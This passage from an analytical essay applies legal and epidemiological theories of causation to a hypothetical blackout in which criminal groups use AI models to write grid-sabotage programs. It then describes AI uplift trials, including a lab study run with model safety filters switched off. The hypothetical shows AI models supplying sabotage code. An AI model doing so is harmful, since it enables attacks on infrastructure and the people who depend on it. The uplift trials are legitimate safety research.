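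In variant (c), the investigator can choose a set of conditions that contains A's program, the group's decision to run it, and control computers that the program could disable. Together these conditions were enough to bring down the grid, but without A's program the rest were not, so A was a cause. The investigator can leave B's program out of the set even though it was also running. A similar set built around B's program shows that B was also a cause.

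In variant (d), a set with only A's program is not enough to bring down the grid, because the grid survives the loss of one program's targets. A set with A's and B's programs is enough, but it stops being enough if A's program is removed. That makes A a cause, and the same reasoning covers B and C. Fumerton and Kress mention a similar case that Wright counts as overdetermination. Five people each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. Under the NESS test, each of the five is a cause of the death, though none was necessary and none could have killed the victim alone.

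In variant (b), model A was a cause because its program was again enough in the circumstances, and the other conditions in its set were not enough without it. Model B was not a cause. Its program never ran, so it was not one of the actual conditions and cannot belong to any set. Under the NESS test, A is a cause in all three variants, though it was not necessary in any of them.

The test also gives a more precise answer about the developer with two faults, who left out a filter and published the model's weights. If the group used the unfiltered online service, the missing filter belongs to a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm, while the published weights were available but unused. The developer can no longer use one fault to excuse the other, and the claimant doesn't have to treat the two as a single fault.

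Some courts have reached similar results without naming the NESS test. Dyrkolbotn's *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* cites a 1995 Florida case in which a protective vest malfunctioned and its wearer died after two shots. The malfunction was not a but-for cause of death, but it would have been one if the first bullet had not been fired, and this was enough for factual causation. The paper also cites *South Coast Framing* (2015), a Californian workers' compensation case about a man who died with several drugs in his body. Two of the drugs were not but-for causes of the death, but their marginal contribution was sufficient. In *Burrage*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to count a contributing drug. Much depends on the area of law, because a looser test is easier to justify in a compensation scheme than in a criminal statute that carries a 20-year prison sentence.

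### Objections

Fumerton and Kress agree that the NESS test improves on the but-for test in some cases, but they think Wright dismisses idle backups too quickly. In one of his examples, a ship cannot reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river, and a second bridge has collapsed further upstream. Wright says the upstream collapse did not cause the delay because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the upstream collapse was an actual fact, and that together with the ship's position and the lack of another route, it guaranteed that the ship would not arrive. In variant (b), it was also a fact that B was available and that the group would turn to it if A failed. Those facts seem to guarantee the outage too, which would make B's availability a cause.

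Wright answers that a set of conditions can guarantee a harm without being causally sufficient for it. A falling barometer may allow a reliable prediction of a storm, but it does not produce the storm. A set is causally sufficient only if every condition in the "if" part of a causal law actually occurred. Model B could bring down the grid only through a program that ran, and no such program ran. Fumerton and Kress accept that this might rescue the test, but say it would make the test circular, because it explains causation using causal laws.

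The charge matters to anyone trying to explain what causation is. It matters much less to an investigator, who already knows that malicious software disables a computer by running on it and only needs a way to combine such facts when a harm has more than enough causes. From the reply, the investigator learns to look for evidence of which process ran to completion. The attacked computers may well contain that evidence, but evidence of what the group would have done without A would have to come from the attackers themselves.

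The test may also count too many things as causes. When a signalman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, his failure is part of a sufficient set, but so is the fact that nobody was supervising him. Fumerton and Kress point out that Bill Gates's failure to watch the signalman then counts as a cause of the crash. They don't consider this fatal to the test, because the legal inquiry is limited to wrongful conduct and proximate cause narrows it further. The Massachusetts court likewise says that judges and juries can exclude a truly trivial cause at the stage of legal causation. If the grid attackers used a translation tool to read an error message, and their program would not have worked otherwise, the tool's developer contributed to the blackout, but that finding would not make the developer liable if it did nothing wrong.

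The test can also miss causes. In an example from Dyrkolbotn, one dose of a poison is deadly, and so are two doses of its antidote, which together do nothing against the poison. Someone who takes all three doses dies, and the poison seems to have contributed. Yet the poison and one dose of antidote are not sufficient for death, assuming that a single dose neutralizes the poison. Adding the second dose makes the set sufficient, but the two doses of antidote would have killed without the poison, so the poison is never a necessary element. Such cases require a factor that can both cause and prevent the harm, so they are probably uncommon, but an AI tool that both attackers and defenders use could be such a factor.

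Chance creates a different problem for the NESS test. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom, which might take one minute or 2,000 years. If the bomb explodes after five minutes, planting it was not part of any set of conditions that guaranteed the explosion, so the NESS test does not count the planting as a cause. The but-for test does, but it too fails if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb set to go off ten minutes later, because the harm would have happened anyway.

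Language models raise this problem in practice because they usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request may produce a working program once and a broken one the next time. Dividing the causal chain into two links helps. The first link passes the but-for test despite the randomness, because the program that A wrote would not have existed without A. The second link passes the NESS test, because once the program existed and the group ran it, it was part of a sufficient set for the outage. The chain as a whole may still pass neither test.

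### Holding some facts fixed

Computer scientists have tried to make such judgements precise with structural causal models, in which equations describe how each fact depends on others. The best-known definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and it also underlies the account of harm by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. It keeps the but-for question but allows the investigator to hold some other facts as they actually were while asking it. In the version from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), a factor caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

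- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the factor, while holding some chosen set of other facts at their actual values, changes the outcome.
- No smaller part of the factor would pass the same test.

The equations for variant (b) are G = max(A, B) and B = 1 − A, where G represents the grid's failure. In the actual case, A is 1 and B is 0. If the investigator holds B at 0 and changes A to 0, G becomes 0, so A was a cause.

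In variant (c), the cause is the pair A and B, and A is only part of it. B was actually 1, and holding it there keeps the grid down whatever happens to A, so the outcome changes only if both change. In (d), each of the three possible pairs is a cause. Halpern acknowledges that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. Any part of a cause in this version is a full cause in the two earlier versions, so the difference in these cases is mostly in the labels. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

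Dyrkolbotn objects to how this method holds facts fixed. In (b), the investigator imagines that A's program is missing and that the group nevertheless leaves B alone, a combination the equations rule out. He calls such impossible situations miracles and argues that they lead to attributing too much. He would allow them only for detecting pre-emption, which is how they are used in (b), so his objection does not count against the finding that A was a cause there.

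Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gave conditions under which a formal version of NESS agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers argues that this version isn't really Wright's test. His example of pre-emption, which has the same equations as variant (b), is a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the trainee does lose his nerve and the supervisor kills the victim, the supervisor's shot does not count as a cause under Halpern's version.

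Beckers's own formalisation follows Wright in allowing causation to pass along a chain, which exposes a defect in the NESS test. Suppose that A's developer had installed a filter and A had refused the group's request. The group would then have turned to B, whose program would have brought down the grid. Because A's refusal led to the use of B, which led to the outage, the plain NESS test would count the refusal as a cause of the outage. Beckers finds the equivalent result unacceptable in a story about two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where one child's decision not to throw counts as a cause of the bottle's breaking. The result would be perverse for AI developers, since a developer whose safeguard worked would count as a cause of the attack.

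Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition also requires that the factor made a difference to how the harm came about. The factor must lead to the harm along some path, and there must be an alternative to the factor that would not have led to the same harm along that path or any part of it. In (b), A's program brought down the grid directly. Without it, the harm would have come through B's program, which is a different path, so A was a cause. When A refuses, the harm comes through B. The alternative to refusing is supplying the program, which would bring down the grid directly, and the definition treats a direct connection as part of every longer path. The refusal therefore fails the added requirement and is not a cause. The definition also gives the expected answers in (c) and (d). Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses it as the causal half of a definition of responsibility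 for AI agents, and adds a condition about whether the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible.

All these methods require someone to write the equations. If A's and B's programs attacked the same computers and A's finished first, the equation G = max(A, B) leaves out the pre-emption and makes B look like a cause. To get the right answer, the model needs separate variables for whether each program ran and whether it disabled anything. Investigators who agree on the mechanism can use a formal definition to settle an argument, but they have to work out the mechanism by other means.

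Whether a developer should escape liability because a substitute was available is a separate question. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright distinguishes causal contribution from the claim that the victim was no worse off.

### Degrees of responsibility and shares

A yes-or-no test treats the only supplier of a sabotage program in the same way as one of fifty. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), wanted a measure that distinguishes them. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, each supporter seems less responsible for the victory than if the vote had been 6–5. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

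1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the cause to become necessary. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already necessary, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to change their votes, so the degree is 1/6.

In variant (c), A's program would have been necessary if B's had not run. That is one change, so A and B each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In (d), A's program would have been necessary if either B's or C's had not run. That is also one change, so each of the three has a degree of 1/2. In (b), A's degree is 1 because B's program was idle in the actual case, and holding a fact at its actual value doesn't count as a change.

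There is some evidence that people think in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game, and participants judged how responsible individual players were for the result. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number.

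Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what they believed. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of marksmen of whom only one has a live bullet. The one who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each marksman's blame equals the probability that the live bullet was his. If a developer thinks attackers are equally likely to depend on its model alone, as in (a), or to use it alongside another sufficient model, as in (c), its degree of blame is half of 1 plus half of 1/2, or 0.75, whichever case turns out to be real.

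Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. They add up to 1.5 in (d) and to 3 if three programs are all necessary, much as the parts of Rothman's lamp add up to 500%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide a fixed total. According to Utrecht University, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern used it in 2019 to divide a group's blame among its members. They proved that it is the only division that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the group's total, members in symmetrical positions get equal shares, and members who make larger marginal contributions get more.

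To apply it to the grid, imagine adding the programs one at a time in every possible order. In each order, the program whose arrival brings down the grid gets the credit, and a program's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which this happens. As a formula, for n programs, program i gets

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other programs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of programs in S. The value v(S) is 1 if the programs in S would bring down the grid and 0 otherwise.

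In (c) there are two orders, and whichever program comes first brings down the grid, so A and B get 1/2 each. In (d) there are six orders, and the program that comes second always makes the difference. Each program comes second in two of them, so each gets 1/3.

| Case | Degree of responsibility of each program used | Shapley value of each program used |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Only A would have served | 1 | 1 |
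| (b) B available but unused | 1 | 1, or 1/2 if B counts as a contributor |
| (c) Two used, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (d) Three used, any two enough | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Three used, all needed | 1 | 1/3 |
| Five used, any three enough | 1/3 | 1/5 |

In general, if attackers use n similar programs and any m of them are enough to cause the harm, each program's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1) and its Shapley value is 1/n. The degree of responsibility measures how close a program came to being necessary. In both (c) and (d), one change would have made A necessary, so A's degree of responsibility is the same. The Shapley value depends on how many programs share the total, so A's share falls when C is added. Someone dividing a bill among developers would need the Shapley value, because degrees of responsibility can add up to more than the bill.

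The entry for (b) shows that the Shapley value cannot replace a test for causation. Because B's program would also have brought down the grid, B gets half the credit for the attack if it is on the list of contributors, even though it played no part. The investigator has to use the NESS test or something like it to decide who belongs on the list before dividing the credit.

Neither number necessarily reflects how much damage each program did. Suppose that the grid fails when 100 substations are down, that A's and B's programs each disable 99 substations with no overlap, and that a fourth model, D, supplies a program that disables one more. As in (d), any two of these programs are enough and none is enough alone. D's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and its Shapley value is 1/3, the same as A's, although A's program did 99 times as much damage. A court might well prefer to divide the loss by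 damage done or by fault. Under the rule that the Minnesota court stated for two railways, the victims could recover the whole loss from either company without waiting for that division.

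## Attributable fraction and the probability of necessity

The NESS test and related tests work only if an investigator can find out how the harm came about. Sometimes the only evidence is how often the harm occurs with and without an AI system. Epidemiologists often face this problem, because a doctor can rarely tell from a tumour what caused it. They compare how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people, which gives some idea of how likely it is that the exposure was necessary in a particular case.

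Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups try to sabotage power grids in one year and 300 of them use model A. Of those 300 groups, 36 (12%) succeed. Of the 700 groups without A, 28 (4%) succeed. The numbers are invented because real trials of AI assistance measure performance on tasks rather than completed attacks. Suppose also, for now, that the two sets of groups were equally capable to begin with.

### Excess cases

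The risk ratio (RR) is the probability of an outcome with an exposure divided by its probability without it, so here it is 12/4, or 3. The attributable fraction among the exposed is

(RR − 1)/RR,

which comes to 2/3, or 67 percent. The counts give the same answer. Without A, the 300 groups that used it would have had about 12 successes instead of 36, so 24 of the 36 are in excess.

For a whole population, the formula also needs p, the share of the population that had the exposure:

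p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1)).

With p = 0.3, this is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent, which matches 24 excess attacks out of 64 successful ones. A regulator who wants to know how many attacks removing model A would prevent needs this figure, but doesn't need to identify which 24. The same is true of diffuse harms such as small frauds, which nobody could investigate one by one.

Both fractions can change even if the model does not. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn against treating such measures as biological constants, because they depend on what else is present in a population. If 90 percent of the groups used A, the population figure would be 64 percent. If a free model as good as A appeared, the success rate without A would rise towards 12 in 100 and both fractions would fall towards zero.

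Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, 12 in every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink develop the disease, compared with 4 of those who only smoke, 3 of those who only drink and 1 of those who do neither. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75 percent of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so 67 percent are attributable to drinking. The total is 142 percent because many of these cancers needed both causes. On the simplest reading, of every 12 cases, 1 would have occurred anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only drinking and 6 needed both.

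In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. The 40 percent figure may still have been too high, but the critics couldn't show that by adding up the shares due to other causes.

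In the 1980s, Senator Orrin Hatch proposed compensating each exposed person with the attributable fraction of the full loss. Greenland and Robins point out that, because of the overlap, two parties who each paid on this basis could together pay more than the victim had lost. In the cancer example, they would pay 142 percent of the loss. Greenland and Robins suggest separating out the cases that needed both exposures and dividing only those between the parties. The party responsible for the smoking would then pay for 3 cases in 12 plus an agreed share of the 6 that needed both exposures, and the other party would pay for 2 cases plus the rest of the 6. Together they would pay 11/12 of the loss. Greenland and Robins leave the division of the 6 to the law, because each exposure was necessary for all of them.

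### The probability of necessity

A judge dealing with one blackout needs to know about that blackout, and the number of excess attacks in a year is only indirect evidence. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity (PN): the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both the exposure and the harm did occur. In symbols,

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

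X = 1 means the exposure was present, Y = 1 means the harm occurred, and Y₀ is what the outcome would have been without the exposure.

The attributable fraction can understate the probability that a given success depended on model A, because it measures only a net difference. If 24 of the 36 successes with A are in excess of the number expected without it, the attributable fraction is 67 percent. But A may have enabled more than 24 of those successes while causing other attacks to fail that would have succeeded without it.

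Suppose that 12 of 100 typical groups would succeed if all of them had A, and four would succeed if none did. At least two very different populations fit those numbers.

| What would happen to the group | Groups, if A never spoils an attack | Groups, if A spoils as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds with or without A | 4 | 0 |
| It succeeds only with A | 8 | 12 |
| It succeeds only without A | 0 | 4 |
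| It fails either way | 88 | 84 |

In the left-hand population, 8 of the 12 successes with A depended on it, so PN is 67 percent. In the right-hand population, all 12 did, so PN is 100 percent. No randomised trial, however large, could distinguish these populations, because each group makes its attempt either with A or without it and nobody sees the other outcome.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out exactly how far such data can go. Let p1 be the risk with the exposure and p0 the risk without it. If the people with and without the exposure are comparable, as they are in a randomised trial, then

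max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

With p1 = 0.12 and p0 = 0.04, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is (p1 − p0)/p1 = 0.08/0.12, or 67 percent. The upper bound is 100 percent, because (1 − p0)/p1 = 0.96/0.12 = 8 and a probability can't exceed 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without more data or stronger assumptions.

The upper bound falls below 100 percent only when the two risks add up to more than 100 percent. If 90 percent of groups succeeded with A and 60 percent without it, PN would lie between 33 and 44 percent. Catastrophes are much rarer than that, so the upper bound will almost always be 100 percent. A trial can therefore show that an AI system was probably necessary for a catastrophe, but it can hardly ever show that the system was probably unnecessary.

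The lower bound is exact if the exposure never prevents the harm, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. This is reasonable for many poisons but less obviously so for a chatbot. A group might trust a broken program that A wrote when it would otherwise have used a reliable published one, or A's developer might notice the request and alert the police. If A prevented 2 successful attacks in every 100 attempts, 10 of the 12 attacks that succeeded with A would have failed without it, and PN would be 83 percent.

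The assumption is partly testable. If A never spoils an attack, giving it to every group must produce at least as many successes as letting the groups choose whether to use it. A trial that found fewer successes would disprove the assumption, but finding more would not prove it.

Another way to get a single number is to assume that a group's success with A is unrelated to whether it would have succeeded without A. PN would then be 96 percent, the share of all groups that fail without A. But this assumption is hard to believe, because a skilled group probably does better in both conditions. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops some estimates based on monotonicity and others based on an independence assumption, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice.

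Facts about the particular group are often a better way to narrow the range. Suppose that 20 of the 100 groups are skilled, and that 8 of those succeed with A and 4 without it. Of the 80 unskilled groups, 4 succeed with A and none without it. The total number of successes is still 12 with A and 4 without it. PN is between 50 and 100 percent for a skilled group, but 100 percent for an unskilled group, since no unskilled group succeeds without A. An investigator who finds out which kind of group attacked the grid therefore learns more than they could from a larger trial. More generally, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of how causes are connected to tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

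### When people choose their own exposure

All these calculations assume that the groups using A are otherwise similar to the groups without it. Outside a trial, groups choose whether to use A, so the difference between the two success rates may partly reflect which groups chose it.

The same recorded attacks are compatible with different values of PN, depending on which groups A attracted. Of the 300 groups that used A, 36 succeeded, and we assume that A never spoils an attack. If A attracted mostly unskilled groups, perhaps only 2 in 100 would have succeeded without it. That is 6 groups, so 30 of the 36 successes depended on A and PN is 83 percent. If A attracted mostly skilled groups, perhaps 8 in 100 would have succeeded without it. That is 24 groups, so only 12 successes depended on A and PN is 33 percent.

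Having both a trial and records of what people did when they were free to choose can help. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who died after taking a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. The manufacturer says the drug makes little difference, and the attributable fraction from the trial is only 12.5 percent. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

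The drug looks protective in these records, but combining them with the trial gives a PN of 100 percent. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, or 28 in 2,000. The records contain 28 deaths among the patients who avoided the drug. These account for all the deaths expected without it, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died if they had avoided it. The drug therefore killed those of them who died, including Mr A.

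Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers to get such a clean result. Still, the example shows that a small effect in a trial does not mean an exposure was probably harmless in a given case. An investigator could do the same calculation for an AI system, but the people in the trial would have to resemble the people who misuse the system in practice.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the forward-looking counterpart of PN. It is the probability that the exposure would produce the harm in a case where both were in fact absent. Of every 100 groups, 96 fail without A, and A would turn between 8 and 12 of those failures into successes, so PS lies between 8.3 and 12.5 percent. Model A was probably necessary for any successful attack in which a group used it, yet giving it to a group that had failed without it would usually not change the outcome. A court dealing with a blackout needs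 PN, while someone deciding whether to release A needs to consider PS.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

Claimants in civil cases usually have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused their injury. The lower bound on PN can be written as 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds 50 percent when the risk ratio (RR) exceeds 2, and some American courts have made this threshold a rule. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list on a defence lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 decision about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if the vaccine more than doubled the risk, it was more likely than not the cause in any given case. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*, national insurance schemes in some countries also use a doubled risk as a basis for accepting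 that a person's work caused their cancer.

The best-known statement of the rule is in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (*43 F.3d 1311*), a 1995 federal appeals court decision. Families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's limb defects. About one in a thousand babies had such defects anyway, so the court required evidence that the rate was above two in a thousand when mothers took the drug. None of the families' epidemiologists could say that it was, and the families lost. The judges also wrote that a risk ratio below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

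If the studies are sound and the claimant is typical of the people in them, a ratio above 2 does put PN above 50 percent. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative for this reason. But the court's comment about lower ratios is arithmetically wrong. With a ratio of 1.5 and a rare harm, PN can be anywhere between 33 and 100 percent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, says that a ratio below 2 alone does not settle whether causation is more likely than not. The claimant may still lose because they bear the burden of proof, but the study hasn't proved the defendant right.

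The judges in *Daubert* accepted that their rule would produce unjust results. If a drug raises the risk by 80 percent, it caused some of the injuries, but none of the injured people can recover damages. They thought compensating everyone would be unfair to the manufacturer, because most of the injuries would have other causes. They also allowed claimants to combine a lower risk ratio with evidence about themselves. In their example, smoking has a risk ratio of 1.5 for some birth defect, but the study did not separate drinkers from non-drinkers. A mother who smoked and never drank might show that smoking more than doubled the risk among non-drinkers. The same reasoning raised PN for the unskilled criminals.

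Not every American court uses the rule. In a 1999 decision on Tortini's list, an appeals court rejected a trial judge's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

### Harms that would have happened later

Greenland and Robins identified a deeper problem with the rule years before *Daubert*. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases, meaning those that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. It leaves out people who would have fallen ill by then anyway but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. Greenland and Robins call every case the exposure contributed to "etiologic", excess or not.

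In their example, 24 soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent. The radiation may have caused harmful mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the rest, in which case it contributed to 25 percent of the cases. But it might instead have brought every case forward by five years, and so contributed to all 24. Without the radiation, the six soldiers who fell ill in the last five years of the study would have stayed healthy until after it ended, and the other 18 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later. Both explanations give the same totals, and a study with more soldiers would not help to distinguish them. That would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

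Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, connect this gap to overdetermination and pre-emption. The cases missing from the attributable fraction are those in which a second set of causes would have produced the disease before the study ended. The more common these cases are, the more the usual figures understate the exposure's role, and a true cause can appear to have no effect. Variant (b) of the grid attack is an extreme example. If every group that used model A would have used model B just as successfully, comparing success rates with and without A would give a risk ratio of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero, even though A's program brought down every one of those grids.

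Legal rules do not always limit responsibility to excess cases. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, says that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise not have happened or would have happened later. On that definition, the attributable fraction can greatly underestimate the probability of causation. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes equating the two as one of the most common errors experts make, and notes that the error has entered court precedents and legislation.

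Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) defends the doubling rule by arguing that epidemiologists can measure risk within particular periods after exposure, so hastened cases need not go undetected. Elsewhere, Tortini accepts that Greenland's objections could be true in a given case but says that the burden of proof stays with the claimant. The argument about periods holds when an exposure acts quickly. If a vaccine causes illness within weeks, a risk ratio measured over those weeks will show it, while one measured over ten years may not.

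The doubling rule can fail no matter how finely we divide time, as another of Greenland and Robins's examples shows. Suppose an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone who has it, and the death rate without it would be constant. The death rate with the exposure is then exactly twice as high in every period, however short. The risk ratio never exceeds 2, so every claimant loses under the rule, even though the exposure shortened each of their lives.

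AI often speeds up work that people could have done without it, so this problem is likely to be common in attacks that use AI. Suppose 100 groups could each eventually break into a grid. Without model A, ten succeed each month for ten months. With A, each group needs half the time, so twenty succeed each month for five months. After four months, there have been 80 attacks instead of 40, so the attributable fraction is 50 percent. After eight months, there have been 100 instead of 80, so it is 20 percent. After ten months it is zero, and someone who compared only the totals at the end of the year would conclude that A had made no difference, even though it hastened every attack.

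Whether the lost time matters depends on what the defenders were doing. If the grid operators were going to repair the flaw at the end of the fifth month, only 50 groups would have got in before the repair without A, whereas all 100 got in with it. The other 50 attacks would never have happened without A, so the acceleration was necessary for half of the harm. An investigator who hears that a group "would have got there anyway" should therefore ask when it would have done so and what defences would have been in place by then.

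Counting every hastened case as fully caused by the exposure ignores how much sooner the harm happened. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have died from the shell or lived another 70 years, so a count of etiologic cases treats the two possibilities alike. They suggest measuring the loss directly when timing matters, for example as years of life lost, but they don't think any single measure is best for every purpose. For a cyberattack, the equivalent might be the number of weeks of warning the defenders lost.

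An exposure can also make a harm worse without changing when it happens. For example, the attack with model A killed 60 people, but a cruder attack without the model would have killed 20. Counting attacks would miss this effect, so Greenland and Robins suggest treating each degree of severity as a separate outcome with its own date.

The leukaemia example also bears on how people interpret the cases outside the attributable fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that the main known risk factors for breast cancer have an attributable fraction of about 25 percent, and that people have used this to suggest that known causes have nothing to do with the other 75 percent. But known causes may have contributed to some of those cancers, if they made them occur earlier. Similarly, if AI had an attributable fraction of 25 percent for serious cyberattacks, we would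 not know from that figure whether AI had played a part in the rest.

### A heatwave with and without emissions

Climate scientists have gone furthest in applying these probabilities to single events. After an extreme event, they run a climate model many times with and without human greenhouse gas emissions, and compare how often the event occurs in each case. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) proposed reporting the results as probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

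They reworked an earlier study of the 2003 European heatwave, defining the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than a reference average across Europe. They took the probability of such a summer in any year to be 0.008 with emissions, or once in 125 years, and 0.0008 without them, or once in 1,250 years. PN is then 1 − 0.0008/0.008, or 0.9. PS is 1 − (1 − 0.008)/(1 − 0.0008), or about 0.007. Emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave, but they were far from sufficient to cause one in that particular year.

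Hannart and colleagues compare this to someone who fires a gun in a place that seems deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would almost certainly be unhurt if nobody had fired, so PN is close to 1. The chance of hitting anyone was tiny, so PS is close to 0. Courts would still hold the shooter responsible despite the low PS. The same would apply to a developer who argued that its model hardly ever enables a successful attack.

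How the event is described matters as much here as it did for the blackout. If the question is whether at least one such heatwave would occur in 200 years of industrial emissions, PN and PS are both about 0.8. That calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, which the paper calls unrealistic.

The figure of 0.9 is also uncertain. The simulations gave a range of 100 to 1,000 years between such summers with emissions and 350 to 2,500 years without them, and Hannart and colleagues picked one value from each range to keep the example simple. Other choices from these ranges could give a PN as high as 0.96 or no evidence that emissions mattered. Climate models also simplify the physics, and researchers can usually run them only 10 to 100 times. That is too few to count events this rare directly, so they have to estimate the probabilities by fitting a statistical curve.

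Even so, this method has a great advantage over anything available for AI. The laws of physics are the same with and without emissions, and scientists can test a climate model against past weather records before they use it to describe a world that nobody has observed. The two assumptions behind the exact formula for PN are also easier to defend. The researchers set the level of emissions in each simulation themselves, so nothing in the simulated climate can influence it, and it is hard to see how emissions could prevent a heatwave that would have occurred without them.

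Nobody has a tested model of the world without a particular AI system. A randomised trial can provide p1 and p0 for its own participants and task, but real attackers who lost access to an AI model would change their tools, target or timing. Tian and Pearl warn that their methods need conditions to stay roughly constant between the observation and the decision. They think this is reasonable for a patient's constitution but less so for economic systems, where people react to constantly changing circumstances. Crime with AI is closer to the economic case, and the success rate without a given model can change within months as other models improve.

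## Uplift trials: measuring what AI access adds

Calculating the probability of necessity (PN) requires knowing how often people succeed with an AI system and how often they succeed without it. Uplift trials can measure both rates. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give everyone the same task, but let only one group use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, patience and anything else that might matter, so a difference in success rates too large to be explained by chance probably comes from the AI.

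The control group normally has internet access. Without it, the measured benefit of AI would include anything participants could have found with a search engine. Some control groups use another AI model instead. For example, the trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new model with a rival one.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also try to hide from scorers which group produced each result, because a scorer who expects AI to help may grade the AI group generously. Participants will still know whether they are using AI, which may affect how hard they try.

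In 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND published early trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out experiments, which is harder than planning them. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

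Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 76 people had only the internet, with firewalls blocking AI tools, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants were told only the goal of each task and had to work out which materials they needed.

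Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. This precaution mattered because the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have picked a mark that favoured either one.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

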